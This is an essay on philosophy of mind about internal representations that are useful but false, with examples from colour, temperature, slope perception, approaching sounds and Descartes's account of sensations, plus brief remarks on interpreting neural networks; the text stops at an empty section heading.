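# Useful but False Representations in Minds and Neural Networks

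## What it means for an internal state to be true, false or useful

A representation is an internal state of a person, animal or machine that stands for something, and that the system uses because it stands for that thing. Cells firing in a rat's hippocampus, a brain area that supports navigation, can stand for the rat's location. A pattern of activity in an image-recognition network can stand for fur. Psychologists and neuroscientists use representations to explain much of behaviour, and researchers use them in a similar way to explain how artificial neural networks arrive at their outputs.

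An internal state can be false and still serve a system well, though philosophers and vision scientists disagree about how far this can go. False representations usually lead to noticeable errors. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) describes the standard pattern, in which correct representations explain success and misrepresentations explain failure. If the cells that represent a rat's location fire as they would at some other spot, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and misses its food. A man who thinks it is earlier than it is misses his train. Cases like these make it natural to suppose that any system that copes well with its surroundings represents them mostly correctly.

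### What a fuel gauge represents

Most of the vocabulary for this disagreement applies even to a device as simple as a car's fuel gauge. Dretske (1984) starts from such instruments in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*. Typically, a float on the petrol is joined by an arm to an electrical sensor, and the current from the sensor moves a needle on the dashboard. Dretske separates what the gauge is about (the tank) from how it represents the tank (as half full, if the needle points to the middle of the dial). He then asks whether what the gauge indicates helps control what happens next. As an example of a representation whose content has no such role, he describes a picture of a black horse used to cover a hole in a wall, since a picture of a white cow would have covered the hole just as well.

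The needle's position is the *vehicle*, the physical state that represents something. The *content* is what it represents, that the tank is half full, and unlike the position, it can be true or false. The *consumer* is whatever part of the system uses the representation to produce behaviour or further processing. The needle's consumer is the driver, but a consumer doesn't need to understand anything. A circuit that switches on a warning light whenever the current drops below a set level is a consumer of the current.

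The vehicle might be a pattern of firing in a brain, or an activation vector in a neural network, which is the list of numbers that one layer computes from a given input. Neural network researchers often speak of "features" instead. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that this word sometimes refers to a unit or direction inside the network and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Using the word only for the thing inside the network is less confusing.

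A state *tracks* a condition when the state varies reliably with the condition, but a state is not about everything it tracks. A fuel gauge's needle tracks the level of petrol, the height of the float, the current in the wire and how much farther the car can go, but it is about only the level of petrol. A state is also not necessarily about what it tracks most closely. Shea's belief that there is milk in the fridge is about milk, but he remarks that it is better evidence that he has been thinking about food than that there is any milk.

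If the float's arm is bent so that the needle sits a quarter of a tank too high, the needle still tracks the petrol as well as before over most of the dial, because each level still has its own position. But nearly every reading is now false. A driver who has worked out the fault can subtract a quarter of a tank to avoid running out, while one who hasn't will eventually run out with the needle well above empty. Tracking a condition is therefore different from representing that it holds, and how much harm the mismatch causes depends on the consumer, in this case the driver.

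The middle position on a gauge means half full because the manufacturer printed the dial that way, but no one assigned meanings to the brain's patterns of firing. Shea uses the term "content question" for the problem of what makes such a pattern mean one thing and not another. He reports that it has no agreed answer, though several theories derive content from biological function or from tracking under favoured conditions.

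### Three standards of truthfulness

Someone who says that a system tracks the world truthfully may be using any of three standards. The first is accurate content, which means that things are the way the system's state represents them. The second is preserved structure, which means that the relations among the states match the relations among things in the world, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. The third and least demanding is carried information, which means that learning which state the system is in would narrow down how the world is.

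*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) uses an example in which a state can meet one of these standards without meeting another. Simulated creatures meet a resource in quantities from 1 to 11 and see each quantity only as red or green. The payoff function, a rule giving the benefit of each quantity, is highest for middling amounts. The paper's illustration is a frog whose eggs hatch only in water that is neither too salty nor too fresh. Two ways to assign the colours are a threshold code and a band code.

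| Quantity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0 | 2 | 10 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 19 | 15 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Threshold code | red | red | red | red | red | red | green | green | green | green | green |
| Band code | red | red | red | green | green | green | green | green | red | red | red |

The threshold code coarsely preserves order, because every red quantity is smaller than every green one. The band code does not preserve order, because red covers both the smallest and the largest quantities, so no ranking of the two colours matches the ranking of the quantities. Berke and colleagues call only codes like the threshold code "veridical", following the earlier models they set out to test. Philosophers more often use the word for accurate content. That use is better here, because preserving order and having accurate content do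 not always coincide.

The two codes carry the same amount of information. Each assigns red to six quantities and green to five, so seeing red leaves six candidates and seeing green leaves five. If all eleven quantities are equally common, either code carries about 0.99 of the 3.46 bits needed to identify the quantity exactly.

The two codes differ greatly in usefulness. Under the threshold code, red quantities yield 11 on average and green ones 9.2, so the colour hardly matters. Under the band code, green quantities yield 17.6 on average and red ones 4. Suppose a creature must choose between two different quantities drawn at random, and takes the better colour whenever the colours differ. With the threshold code it gets 10.7 on average, scarcely more than the 10.2 it would get by choosing blindly. With the band code it gets 13.9, even though that code discards the order of the quantities,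 and it would get only 14.9 if it saw the exact quantities.

That result depends on how the benefit varies with the quantity, because a state is useful only for some purpose. If the benefit equalled the quantity, red and green would each have an average benefit of 6 under the band code, so the colour would be no help in choosing. Under the threshold code, the average benefit would be 3.5 for one colour and 9 for the other.

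This arithmetic does not settle whether the band code has accurate content, because the table does not fix what "green" means. If "green" means that there is more of the resource than in anything red, the code is wrong whenever it puts green things above 9, 10 or 11, but if it means a payoff of at least 15, the code is always right. The philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) published this objection to the claim that evolution favours false perception: in the models behind that claim, an accurate representation of payoffs beats an accurate representation of quantities, and neither is false. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez uses "truth" only for truths about the world apart from the perceiver, but grants that a system that misses those might still track truths about usefulness.

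The same uncertainty affects real animals. Male jewel beetles try to mate with a certain kind of brown beer bottle. The obvious interpretation is that the beetle mistakes the bottle for a female, but Martínez notes a suggestion by the philosopher Jonathan Cohen that the beetle's perceptual state may represent only a shiny brown surface. The bottle has such a surface, so on that reading the beetle perceives it correctly, even though trying to mate with it is futile.

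Preserved structure and carried information are easier to measure than content, but neither can stand in for it. The gauge with the bent arm preserves order perfectly (more petrol, higher needle) and is still wrong by a quarter of a tank. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. At first she reaches to the left for things that are on her right. Yet her visual states depend on the scene as tightly as anyone else's, so they carry just as much information about where things are. Measuring information alone would therefore give no grounds for calling those states mistaken.

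### Misleading the system and misleading a reader

A false representation can mislead the system that uses it. Scientists who measure the internal states of a brain or neural network to infer what it is doing can also draw the wrong conclusion, even when the system itself has made no error.

The prism glasses mislead only the system. The wearer's visual system misplaces the object, so her hand goes to the wrong side, but an experimenter who knows about the glasses can explain exactly what happened.

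In the reverse case, a system works correctly and the only error is in an observer's interpretation of it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles that engineers understand completely. They removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three video games would still start, much as a neuroscientist might study an animal after damage to part of its brain. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, which could lead an observer to conclude that the chip contains, for instance, a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out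 simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game needs and another does not.

The same thing can happen with states that carry information about the world, which are better candidates for representations than a transistor is. Baker and colleagues imagine a rat looking for food in a maze. Its neural activity might carry detailed information about the texture of the walls, which a simple decoder could extract, even though that information has no effect on where the rat goes. A researcher who built the decoder and concluded that the rat steers by texture would be wrong, but the rat itself would not have made an error. This mistake is easier to make in machine learning because, as Williams and colleagues observe, people in the field sometimes call any intermediate activation pattern a "representation", whether or not it has a clear role in encoding anything.

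### A weak question and a strong one

The weak claim, that some useful states are false, is true, and nobody in this debate denies it. Baker and colleagues give the example of a creature that represents a predator as nearby. Failing to flee from a predator does far more harm than fleeing from nothing, so the creature may do better to err heavily on the side of alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fleeing does 1 unit of harm and staying put in front of a real predator does 100. Then fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above one in a hundred, and an alarm that is wrong nineteen times out of twenty is still well worth having.

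In its strong form, the question is whether a whole class of useful states could be false nearly all the time, with few or no correct instances to explain their usefulness. The jumpy alarm is not an example. Most of its alarms are false, but it is useful because one in twenty is correct, and the creature's calm states, which are far more common, are nearly always correct. Colour experience may be an example. *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (Mendelovici, 2012) takes seriously the possibility that nothing has the colours we see. Our colour experiences would then be wrong in the same way in the same circumstances, which Mendelovici calls reliable misrepresentation. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues make a much broader claim. Berke and colleagues summarise it as the view that "illusions are the rule", and that even space and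 time may have little or no basis in external reality.

If either view is right, the usefulness must come from something other than truth. The obvious candidate is tracking, since a state could vary reliably with something that matters to the animal while representing something else. Whether that is possible depends on what determines a state's content. If a state simply represents whatever it tracks when it is working well, then the idea of a class of states that work well but are nearly always false is close to a contradiction.

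## Reliable misrepresentation and its candidate cases

Mendelovici sets three conditions for reliable misrepresentation. First, a creature has a type of internal state that attributes some property to things, as the experience of a ripe tomato attributes redness to the tomato. Second, most or all of those things lack the property. Third, the state occurs, and is wrong, in the same kinds of circumstances on separate occasions. The conditions apply only to states that represent things as being a certain way, such as perceptions and beliefs. A desire for a red car does not attribute redness to any car, so it cannot be wrong in this sense.

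The condition that "most or all" attributions of the property be false was too weak. The philosopher Marc Artiga pointed out that the jumpy creature, whose predator alarms are nearly always false, seems to meet it. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, therefore changed the condition to require that every attribution be false. She also doubts that the alarms met the original conditions, because many different things set off false alarms and so the error would not recur in any one kind of circumstance.

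The word "reliable" comes from the theory of testing. A test is reliable if people who take it twice get about the same score, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Mendelovici gives the example of the SAT, the American college admissions test. Some critics say it predicts college success poorly, but they generally agree that a student's scores are stable. If aptitude doesn't keep the scores stable, something else must, and it may be hours of preparation or the parents' income. A reliable misrepresentation similarly tracks one property while representing another.

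### Hallucinations, slips and illusions

Other kinds of error leave a representation mostly right. A feverish man who sees a spider on a bare wall is hallucinating. Nothing on the wall regularly causes that experience, and most of his experiences of spiders have come from spiders. Mendelovici compares hallucination to a one-off computer fault during the marking of the SAT. An occasional error, unlike a hallucination, has an outside cause. In an example she takes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, someone who usually recognises cows mistakes a fat horse in the distance for a cow.

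Illusions are harder to separate from reliable misrepresentation, because they recur. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length always look unequal because the fins at their ends point in opposite directions. But the same visual system judges most lengths well, and the illusion may be a side effect of a design that is as good as it could be. Mendelovici compares this to a test that scores most people accurately but underrates those whose first language is not English. The drawbacks of removing that distortion might outweigh the benefits.

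A representation that reliably misrepresents is not correct on other occasions. According to the 2016 paper, the error in the clearest examples also covers a whole family of states. If nothing is coloured, experiences of blue are as wrong as experiences of red. Some thoughts about colour could still be true, such as the thought that red is more like orange than like blue, or that a certain object is not red, because they attribute no colour to any object. Mendelovici also treats the error as relative to a creature. If objects on another planet had the colours that objects here only seem to have, a person there with the same experiences would see correctly.

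### Why a constant error can be useful

Mendelovici argues that misrepresentation can help a creature *re-identify* an object. Suppose that nothing is red, but a driver's car always looks red to her. She can still find it in a car park by looking for red, because it looks the same as when she left it and most of the other cars look different.

Her second argument is about telling kinds apart. Suppose that no food has the sweetness or bitterness that people taste in it. Food that tastes sweet still contains a lot of sucrose, fructose or other sugar, and food that tastes bitter contains one of many compounds that are often toxic. A person who eats what tastes sweet and spits out what tastes bitter gets energy and avoids poison. This requires two different states, each of which occurs consistently with one kind of food, and a different response to each. It would not matter which taste went with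 which food. If toxins tasted sweet and sugar tasted bitter, a creature that ate what tasted bitter and spat out what tasted sweet would have the same diet.

A consistent misrepresentation is useful only if it also tracks something that matters for the task. If every car looked red to a driver, the color would not help her find her own. Berke and colleagues gave their simulated creatures red and green codes that were both perfectly consistent, but only one had boundaries where the payoff changed.

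The argument also doesn't explain why a useful state would be false. In *Heat, Color, Shape, and Taste*, the philosopher McGinn discusses Galileo's view that some of the qualities we perceive have no basis in external things, and asks why animals would impose such qualities on the world. Usefulness explains why a creature would have steady and distinct states. But the driver would find her car just as easily if her experience truthfully represented its paint, and the eater would avoid poison just as well if bitterness simply meant "probably toxic". So a state's usefulness is no evidence that its content is false. Showing that the content is false takes a separate argument about what the state represents, and the candidates from perception differ mainly in how good that argument is.

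### Colour

Few dispute that colour experience tracks a surface's *reflectance*, the share of incoming light that the surface sends back at each wavelength. Differences in reflectance are the main reason tomatoes and limes look different in the same light.

Colour eliminativists hold that no object is coloured. On their view, a person looking at a tomato has an experience that represents its skin as having a simple quality, a redness spread over the surface. They think the skin lacks this quality, so the experience is false even though it tracks the skin's reflectance. Others hold that colours are reflectances. On this view, redness is a type of reflectance, experiences of red represent it, and most of them are true. Its defenders can admit that red doesn't look like a reflectance, since water doesn't look like a compound of hydrogen and oxygen either.

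On the reflectance view, a colour cannot be one exact reflectance, because different reflectances can look the same. Parchment's student essay *Closing the Representational Gap* (2016) describes two coffee cups with different reflectances that match under incandescent bulbs but not under fluorescent ones. A colour therefore has to be a large group of reflectances, which may have little in common beyond their effect on human eyes. Eyes also vary from person to person. The lens yellows with age, so a cup may look slightly different to an old person and a young one, and nothing about the cup seems to determine who is right.

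These facts are compatible with things really being coloured. Being heavy enough to break a certain shelf also groups very different things by their effect, yet many things really have that property. Someone who thinks colours are reflectances can accept that "red" covers an untidy group, and that people disagree about its edges, and still hold that ripe tomatoes clearly belong to it. But because the group is untidy, we can't settle the question by finding a single physical property that neatly matches the experience.

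Mendelovici's argument does not depend on the answer, because her original paper claims only that permanent error about colour is a real possibility, and that tracking theories have trouble allowing for it. If the eliminativists are right, every attribution of a colour is false, so colour meets even her strict definition. Taste raises the same choice, since sweetness is either a quality that sugar lacks or just a high sugar content. In 2016, Mendelovici added moral judgement as a possible case. If nothing is right or wrong, then the judgement that a murder was wrong is false, even though people make such judgements in fairly consistent circumstances.

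### Temperature

In *Of sensory systems and the “aboutness” of mental states*, Kathleen Akins (1996) uses the physiology of the skin to argue against a general view of the senses. The UCSD lecture slides *What is Represented in the Brain?*, which cover her paper, describe this as the view that the senses correlate reliably with conditions in the world, preserve the relations among those conditions and add no interpretation of their own. The natural picture of the skin as containing many small thermometers is an example of this view.

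The temperature sense does badly on all of these counts. The skin has receptors for warmth, receptors for cold and two other kinds that produce pain at extreme temperatures. The mixture varies over the body, so a bather wading into a cold lake feels a greater chill at her belly than at her feet, as Parchment notes. A cold receptor fires fastest at one temperature and more slowly on either side of it, so the same firing rate can correspond to two temperatures. Receptors also respond to changes in temperature. When the skin warms, a warmth receptor's firing rate rises sharply and then falls to a new steady level.

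The response to change explains an old demonstration. A person keeps one hand in cold water and the other in hot water for a while, then puts both into the same tepid water. The tepid water feels warm to the hand that was in cold water and cool to the other.

In a passage that the UCSD slides quote, Akins regards the temperature-sensing system as a solution to the body's various thermal needs, which include warning of damage before it happens. She denies that it is "merely inept, a defective indicator of surface temperature". Rapid cooling or heating can be dangerous whatever the actual temperature. She calls senses like this "narcissistic" because their signals concern what a condition means for the organism. The slides compare this to a bacterium in a chemical gradient, which needs to detect whether it is moving up or down the gradient but doesn't need to know the actual concentration.

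Whether the tepid water produces a false experience again depends on what the experience represents. If each hand's sensation attributes a temperature to the water, at least one of them is wrong. But Gray (2013), in *What do our experiences of heat and cold represent?*, argues that such experiences represent the flow of thermal energy into or out of the body. If the water is at 25°C, and one hand has cooled to 15°C while the other has warmed to 35°C, heat flows into the cool hand and out of the warm one, so both sensations are correct on this account. The account also fits the fact that a metal bench feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature, since metal draws heat from the skin faster. Gray (2023), in *Thermal Perception and Its Relation to Touch*, again holds that the experiences represent heat passing to a part of the body, not a thermal property of an object.

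Akins sometimes goes further and calls sensory systems "nonrepresentational", which would mean they have no content that could be false. Even if a sensation of warmth does attribute a temperature to the water, it doesn't meet Mendelovici's strict definition, because water that feels warm often is warm. It would meet the definition only if felt warmth were a quality that no water has, just as eliminativists about color hold that no object is red.

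### Slopes and viewing angles

Hills look steeper than they are. People usually overestimate their slope by between 5° and 25°, according to *Things are looking (farther) up* (Shaffer, Juarez and colleagues, 2026). In classic studies reviewed in *Perceptual Scale Expansion* (Durgin and Li, 2011), people judged a 31° hill to be about 1.6 times as steep as it was, and a 5° hill about four times as steep.

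Durgin and Li traced part of this error to people's sense of where they are looking. They had students stand on a sloping field, look at a golf ball between 2 and 9 metres away, and estimate how many degrees below horizontal their gaze was. Among the sixteen students whose data they kept, estimates rose by 1.53° for every real degree. A second experiment avoided numerical estimates, because people might simply be bad at putting numbers on angles. Sixteen other students used a small robot to move a ball back and forth until their gaze at it seemed exactly halfway between straight ahead and straight down. The correct angle was 45°, but on average they stopped the ball at 31°.

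Similar figures come from other tasks. In a third experiment, Durgin and Li showed people gravel-covered boards at slants from about 4° to 48°. Shaffer and colleagues put people's heads at known angles and asked them to estimate the angle, and blindfolding them hardly changed the results. Tardeh, Xu and Durgin (2024), in *Default Reference Frames for Angular Expansion in the Perception of Visual Direction*, found a factor of about 1.5 even when people lay on their backs and looked up into an almost empty virtual scene.

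| What people judged | Perceived degrees per real degree | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Downward gaze, outdoors | 1.53 | Durgin and Li |
| Slant of a gravel surface | 1.52 | Durgin and Li |
| Gaze up and down, virtual reality | 1.46 | Durgin and Li |
| Upward tilt of the head | 1.56 | Shaffer and colleagues |
| Sideways turn of the head | 1.26 | Shaffer and colleagues |

People exaggerate both the downward angle of their gaze and the slant of the ground relative to their line of sight, by about the same factor, so level ground looks flat. If they exaggerated only the angle of their gaze, it would seem to slope downwards. But exaggerating that angle makes distances look shorter. For someone on level ground whose eyes are 1.6 metres up, a spot 9 metres away lies about 10° below horizontal, and if she takes the angle to be 15°, the spot should seem about 6 metres away. The non-golfers in the first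 experiment remembered the farthest ball, at 9 metres, as 6.4 metres away. The four golfers said 10.3 metres on average, but they exaggerated the angle of their gaze about as much as everyone else. Durgin and Li infer that golf had taught the golfers to correct their answers without changing how the distance looked.

The proposed benefit is finer detail where walkers need it. Durgin and Li imagine a stage of processing that can pass on only 32 different values of an angle. The values would be 2.8° apart if they were spaced evenly between horizontal and vertical. If 24 of them instead cover the half of the range nearest the horizontal, where people mostly look as they walk, they are only 1.9° apart there. The other eight are then 5.6° apart in the steeper half, which makes steep angles harder to tell apart, a drawback Durgin and Li acknowledge. The exaggeration arises if the rest of the brain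 treats the 32 values as evenly spaced. An angle of 45° then comes out as 24/32 of 90°, or 67.5°, which is one and a half times the true angle.

The error need not prevent accurate action, because people adjust their movements to it. People who look at a target and then walk to it without seeing usually stop in about the right place, at least for targets up to 20 metres away. Durgin and Li compare this to wearing prism glasses, which people adapt to until they can reach accurately again. Walkers have had a lifetime to adapt to their own visual systems. Durgin and Li conclude that predictable and precise perception matters more than accurate perception for controlling movement.

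This makes it harder to say that the content is false. Walking relies on the state that occurs at a gaze angle of 30° as a sign of 30°, or at least of the right distance, while the robot drivers treated nearly the same state as a sign of 45°. Two consumers seem to use one state as a sign of different things. The estimates also might not reveal how the visual system itself codes the angle. *Do Explicit Estimates of Angular Declination Become Ungrounded* suggests that people's conscious access to the angles used in computing distance may be "somewhat fragile".

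A rival to the efficient-coding explanation of steep-looking hills is that a slope looks steeper the more energy a person expects to spend climbing it. Linkenauger and Readman (2020), in *Influence of Perceptual-Motor Calibration on the Perception of Geographical Slope*, had people walk in virtual reality at a constant speed while the scene moved past them either quickly or slowly. This changed how much effort they expected a distance to take, without tiring them, and affected their later estimates of slopes. But some differences in such estimates may reflect what people know about hills rather than how hills look to them. Dean, Oh and colleagues (2016), in *Do Individual Differences and Aging Effects in the Estimation of Geographical Slant*, studied 106 people and found effects of fitness only in those with no experience of judging slopes, which they take as a sign that the effects come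 from thinking rather than seeing.

### Approaching sounds

Hearing often gives the first warning of something coming from behind or in the dark. Neuhoff (2016), in *Looming sounds are perceived as faster than receding sounds*, reviews experiments, many of them his own, in which a sound moves towards listeners or away from them and stops at the same distance either way. Listeners judge the approaching sound to be closer. They also expect approaching sounds to arrive sooner than they would. Neuhoff explains the bias as a margin of safety, which evolution would favour for the same reason as the jumpy predator alarm. In support, he cites findings that the bias is larger in weaker or less fit people and that rhesus monkeys respond similarly.

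In a 2016 experiment by Neuhoff, 77 listeners wearing headphones heard a simulated object approach or recede at 34, 45 or 56 miles an hour. On average they judged approaching objects to be moving at 39 miles an hour and receding ones at 32. In case they had guessed the purpose of the study, Neuhoff repeated it with 200 other people, each of whom heard movement in only one direction. Their average estimates were 36 miles an hour for approaching objects and 28 for receding ones.

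These results show a difference between the two directions, but they don't show that approaching sounds seem faster than they are. The true average was 45 miles an hour, so listeners underestimated the speed in both directions, and their estimates for approaching sounds were closer to the truth. Neuhoff sets the absolute figures aside because people are generally poor at naming speeds. Distance estimates have a similar problem. Merz, Förster and colleagues point out in *No error on the side of safety* (2026) that in one of Neuhoff's 2001 experiments, listeners placed sounds 20 metres away at around 5 metres whichever way the sounds were moving, so most of that error was not due to approach.

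Merz and colleagues tested for the safety margin more directly. They played tones that grew louder or softer by 15 decibels, as if the source were approaching or receding. After each one, listeners heard a short comparison tone and said whether it was as loud as the end of the first. If people hear approaching things as nearer than they are, they should remember a rising tone as ending louder than it did. In the first experiment they did not, and if anything they remembered it as ending softer. The second experiment added steady tones so that Merz and colleagues could subtract general errors in judging loudness. After this correction, listeners' judgments of the final loudness of rising tones were almost exactly right, with a score of 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. Falling tones scored −0.41, which means that listeners heard them as ending louder than they did.

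The two directions still differed, but people misjudged the sounds that posed no threat. Merz and colleagues suggest that people's expectations about speed distort what they hear, and distort it less when something is approaching, because approaching things attract more attention. If so, the state most useful for survival is also the more accurate one. But their experiments tested loudness, not distance or time of arrival, so they do not explain away the finding that people expect approaching things to arrive sooner than they do. That finding also holds for sight. *Judging time-to-passage of looming sounds* describes a 1990 experiment in which people watched a car approach, lost sight of it and pressed a button when they thought it would reach them. They pressed too early, by 20 to 40 per cent of the actual time.

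### Errors of degree and properties that nothing has

If approaching sounds do seem nearer than they are, hearing gets the amount of a real property wrong, as vision does with slopes. Taken literally, even Mendelovici's strict definition can cover such an error. Suppose surfaces at 30° always look as if they are at 45°, and nothing else does. Then every attribution of a 45° slope is false, and false in the same circumstances, like the readings of the fuel gauge with the bent arm.

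But some slopes really are 45°, and a protractor would show how far off the perceiver's estimate is. Steeper surfaces also still look steeper, so a walker who wants the gentler of two paths will usually be right to take the one that looks gentler. Her true judgements about which slope is steeper therefore explain much of the usefulness of her false judgements about angle. She can sometimes get the order wrong too. Durgin and Li cite evidence that the far part of an evenly sloping path looks steeper than the near part, so it is safest to compare slopes at similar distances.

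If eliminativism is right, nothing has any amount of the red that a tomato seems to have, so no instrument could measure how far the tomato is from that red. The judgement that one tomato is redder than another is also false. All the usefulness of colour vision must then come from the correspondence between experiences and reflectances. Colour is therefore relevant, unlike steep-looking hills, to the strong question about useful states that are nearly always false.

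In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett ask which false beliefs evolution might have favoured for their own sake. Their standard is demanding. The belief must have helped our ancestors systematically, not by luck. The benefit must come from believing something false, not merely from acting cautiously. The belief also can't be a by-product of a biased system that is useful for other reasons. The second condition bears on the approaching car, since a person can jump out of the way early without believing that the car is nearer than it is.

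One idea is that some delusions work like a shear pin, a part designed to break so that the rest of a machine survives an overload. *The epistemic innocence of motivated delusions* describes how. Under extreme stress, the mechanisms that normally limit the influence of wishes on belief would fail, and the person would come to believe something comforting. Even though she has no evidence for the belief, it could protect her self-esteem and prevent worse psychological damage.

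McKay and Dennett conclude that positive illusions are the only false beliefs, among the candidates they survey, that are adaptive in themselves. *Adaptive value of positive illusions* lists these as overly favourable views of oneself, an exaggerated sense of control over events and unrealistic optimism about the future. These are all errors of degree. People who overrate their abilities do have abilities, and optimists who overestimate their chances usually have some chance. Positive illusions are therefore closer to seeing a hill as too steep than to seeing a car as red in a world without colour.

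## Descartes on sensations as guides to bodily welfare

Akins described temperature sensations as signals about the body's needs, and René Descartes had described all sensations similarly in the *Meditations* (1641). In the sixth and last meditation, he argues that nature gave us sensations to show the mind what benefits or harms the whole made up of mind and body. He considers them clear enough for that purpose. He thinks people misuse sensations when they treat them as evidence of what things outside us are like in themselves, because sensations reveal very little about this, and only confusedly.

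Descartes held that the mind, which thinks and takes up no space, is a different substance from the body, which takes up space and doesn't think, but that the two are very closely united. He remarks that a person feels pain when her body is injured, rather than just observing the injury as a pilot sees damage to his ship. Without the union, she would understand that her body needed food but would never feel hungry. In the *Principles of Philosophy* (1644, part II, section 3), he writes that the senses normally inform us of the good or harm that bodies can do us, and show us what bodies are like in themselves only occasionally and by accident. He leaves it to the intellect to find out what bodies really are.

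Descartes's physics gave him a reason to separate the usefulness of sensations from their accuracy. In *Withdrawal from the Senses and Cartesian Physics in the Meditations*, Patterson quotes a letter in which Descartes says that the *Meditations* contains all the foundations of his physics, and asks his correspondent not to tell supporters of Aristotle. Aristotle's supporters believed that objects have qualities resembling our sensations of colour and heat. In Descartes's physics, bodies have only properties such as size, shape and motion. He therefore had to explain how sensations could be so useful when bodies have no qualities resembling them.

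### Signs that do not resemble their causes

Descartes begins his explanation with words. In a treatise on light written before the *Meditations*, now in *The World and Other Writings*, he points out that a word can make us think of a thing it doesn't resemble, and that we can understand a remark perfectly without being able to say afterwards which language it was in. He argues that if human convention can establish such signs, nature can too, as it has with tears, which signify sorrow without resembling it.

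Descartes takes his main examples from touch because it was considered the most trustworthy sense. A child falling asleep feels a tickle when someone draws a feather over his lips, but nothing in the feather resembles a tickle. A soldier coming back from battle feels pain and thinks he is wounded, but a surgeon takes off his armour and finds a strap caught underneath and pressing on him. If touch had put an image of the strap into the soldier's mind, he would not have needed the surgeon. Descartes offers these cases only as grounds for doubting that light resembles our sensation of it.

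Descartes makes a stronger argument about heat. Intense heat feels like a kind of pain and gentle heat like a kind of tickling, so if nothing outside us resembles pain or tickling, we have no reason to expect anything that resembles felt heat. Rubbing our hands together warms them, which suggests that moving the small parts of the skin is enough to produce the sensation. In the *Meditations*, he argues that because a fire warms us at a distance and hurts us close up, we have no more reason to think that something in the fire resembles the warmth than that something in it resembles the pain. *Sensations and Phenomenology* quotes a passage from the *Principles* in which he extends the argument to all sensations. The pain of a sword cut differs from the movement of the sword as much as any colour or sound does, so the nature of the mind must allow mere movements to produce all our other sensations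 too.

Descartes denies that we see by means of resemblance, even though the eye forms pictures of objects. In *Optics*, he describes the picture at the back of an ox's eye and accepts that what passes from the eye into the brain still bears some resemblance to the object. But if we saw by means of that resemblance, he argues, we would need a second pair of eyes inside the brain to look at the picture.

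A sensation can track its cause without resembling it. Descartes infers from the variety of colours, sounds and tastes that bodies vary in corresponding ways, whether or not these variations resemble the sensations. His account shares this point with the modern view that colour experience tracks reflectance.

### Pain in a missing foot and thirst in dropsy

Some of these signs harm us, which is odd if nature set them up for our benefit. People who had lost an arm or a leg told Descartes that they sometimes still felt pain in the missing limb. People with dropsy, an old name for swelling caused by excess fluid, feel thirsty even though drinking makes them worse. Descartes explains both errors by the way signals reach the mind.

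Descartes argues that the mind responds directly only to the brain, and perhaps only to one small part of it. Whenever that part is in the same state, the mind has the same sensation, whatever the rest of the body is doing. The nerves run to the brain like strings, and pulling a string in the middle can move the near end exactly as pulling the far end would. The nerve from the foot passes through the leg, thigh, loins, back and neck, so a disturbance anywhere along it can cause the same motion in the brain as an injury to the foot. The mind then feels pain in the foot, even if the foot is missing.

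God could have paired this brain motion with a different sensation, such as an awareness of the motion itself or of the nerve somewhere along its route. But Descartes argues that no other sensation would have protected the body so well, because the motion usually begins with an injury to the foot, and a pain there prompts us to deal with the cause. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the motion starts in the foot 95 times in a hundred, in the leg four times and in the brain once. Because the motion is the same each time, no single sensation could be right in every case, but a pain in the foot would be right 95 times, compared with four for a pain in the leg.

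The same reasoning applies to thirst. A dry throat usually means the body needs water, and it moves the nerves in a person with dropsy just as it would in a healthy person. Descartes says it is better for thirst to deceive us when we have dropsy than to deceive us whenever we are well.

For Descartes, the best sensation for a given brain motion is the one that preserves a healthy person "most effectively and most frequently". The sensation that does so most effectively could differ from the one that does so most frequently. If a brain motion occasionally signaled mortal danger but usually signaled nothing, the most effective sensation might be an alarm that was usually false, like the jumpy creature's. Descartes does not discuss such a case. He thinks that all our sensations concerning bodily welfare are true far more often than not.

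### Why errors of the senses were a problem about God

Even rare errors in our sensations are a problem for Descartes, because his proof that physical things exist relies on God's honesty. He argues that we have a strong inclination to believe that bodies cause our sensations, and no faculty for discovering that something else does, so God would be a deceiver if the belief were false. But then it seems that God should not have given us a thirst that misleads us either.

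Descartes rejects the excuse that illness has corrupted the patient's nature, because a sick man is as much God's creature as a healthy one. He adds that a badly made clock obeys the laws of nature as strictly as a good one, and we call it faulty only by comparison with what its maker wanted. We could describe the patient's body in the same way if it were merely a machine. But a mind joined to that body feels thirst when drink would do harm, and Descartes admits that this is a genuine error of nature.

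Descartes's defence is that a fixed pairing of brain motions with sensations must sometimes mislead, that God chose the best pairing, and that we have the means to correct the errors. We can check one sense against another, remember what happened before and work out the causes, so a patient who understands dropsy can refuse to drink despite feeling thirsty.

This argument shows at most that a pain in the foot is the best response to a given motion in the brain, not that God had to build nerves whose signals are the same wherever they start. Descartes comes closest to answering this objection when he discusses a man who eats poison hidden in pleasant-tasting food. He says that human beings are limited, so we should expect their nature to have only limited perfection.

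The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes attacked the assumption about honesty in objections that Descartes published with the book. He argued that people generally see nothing wrong when doctors deceive patients for the sake of their health, or fathers deceive children for their own good, and that God might do the same. Descartes answered that his proof requires only that we are not deceived where our error would reveal a will to deceive in God. He did not explain why God could not have such a will out of kindness. If Hobbes is right, God's goodness guarantees that our sensations are useful, but not that they are true.

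### False judgements and false ideas

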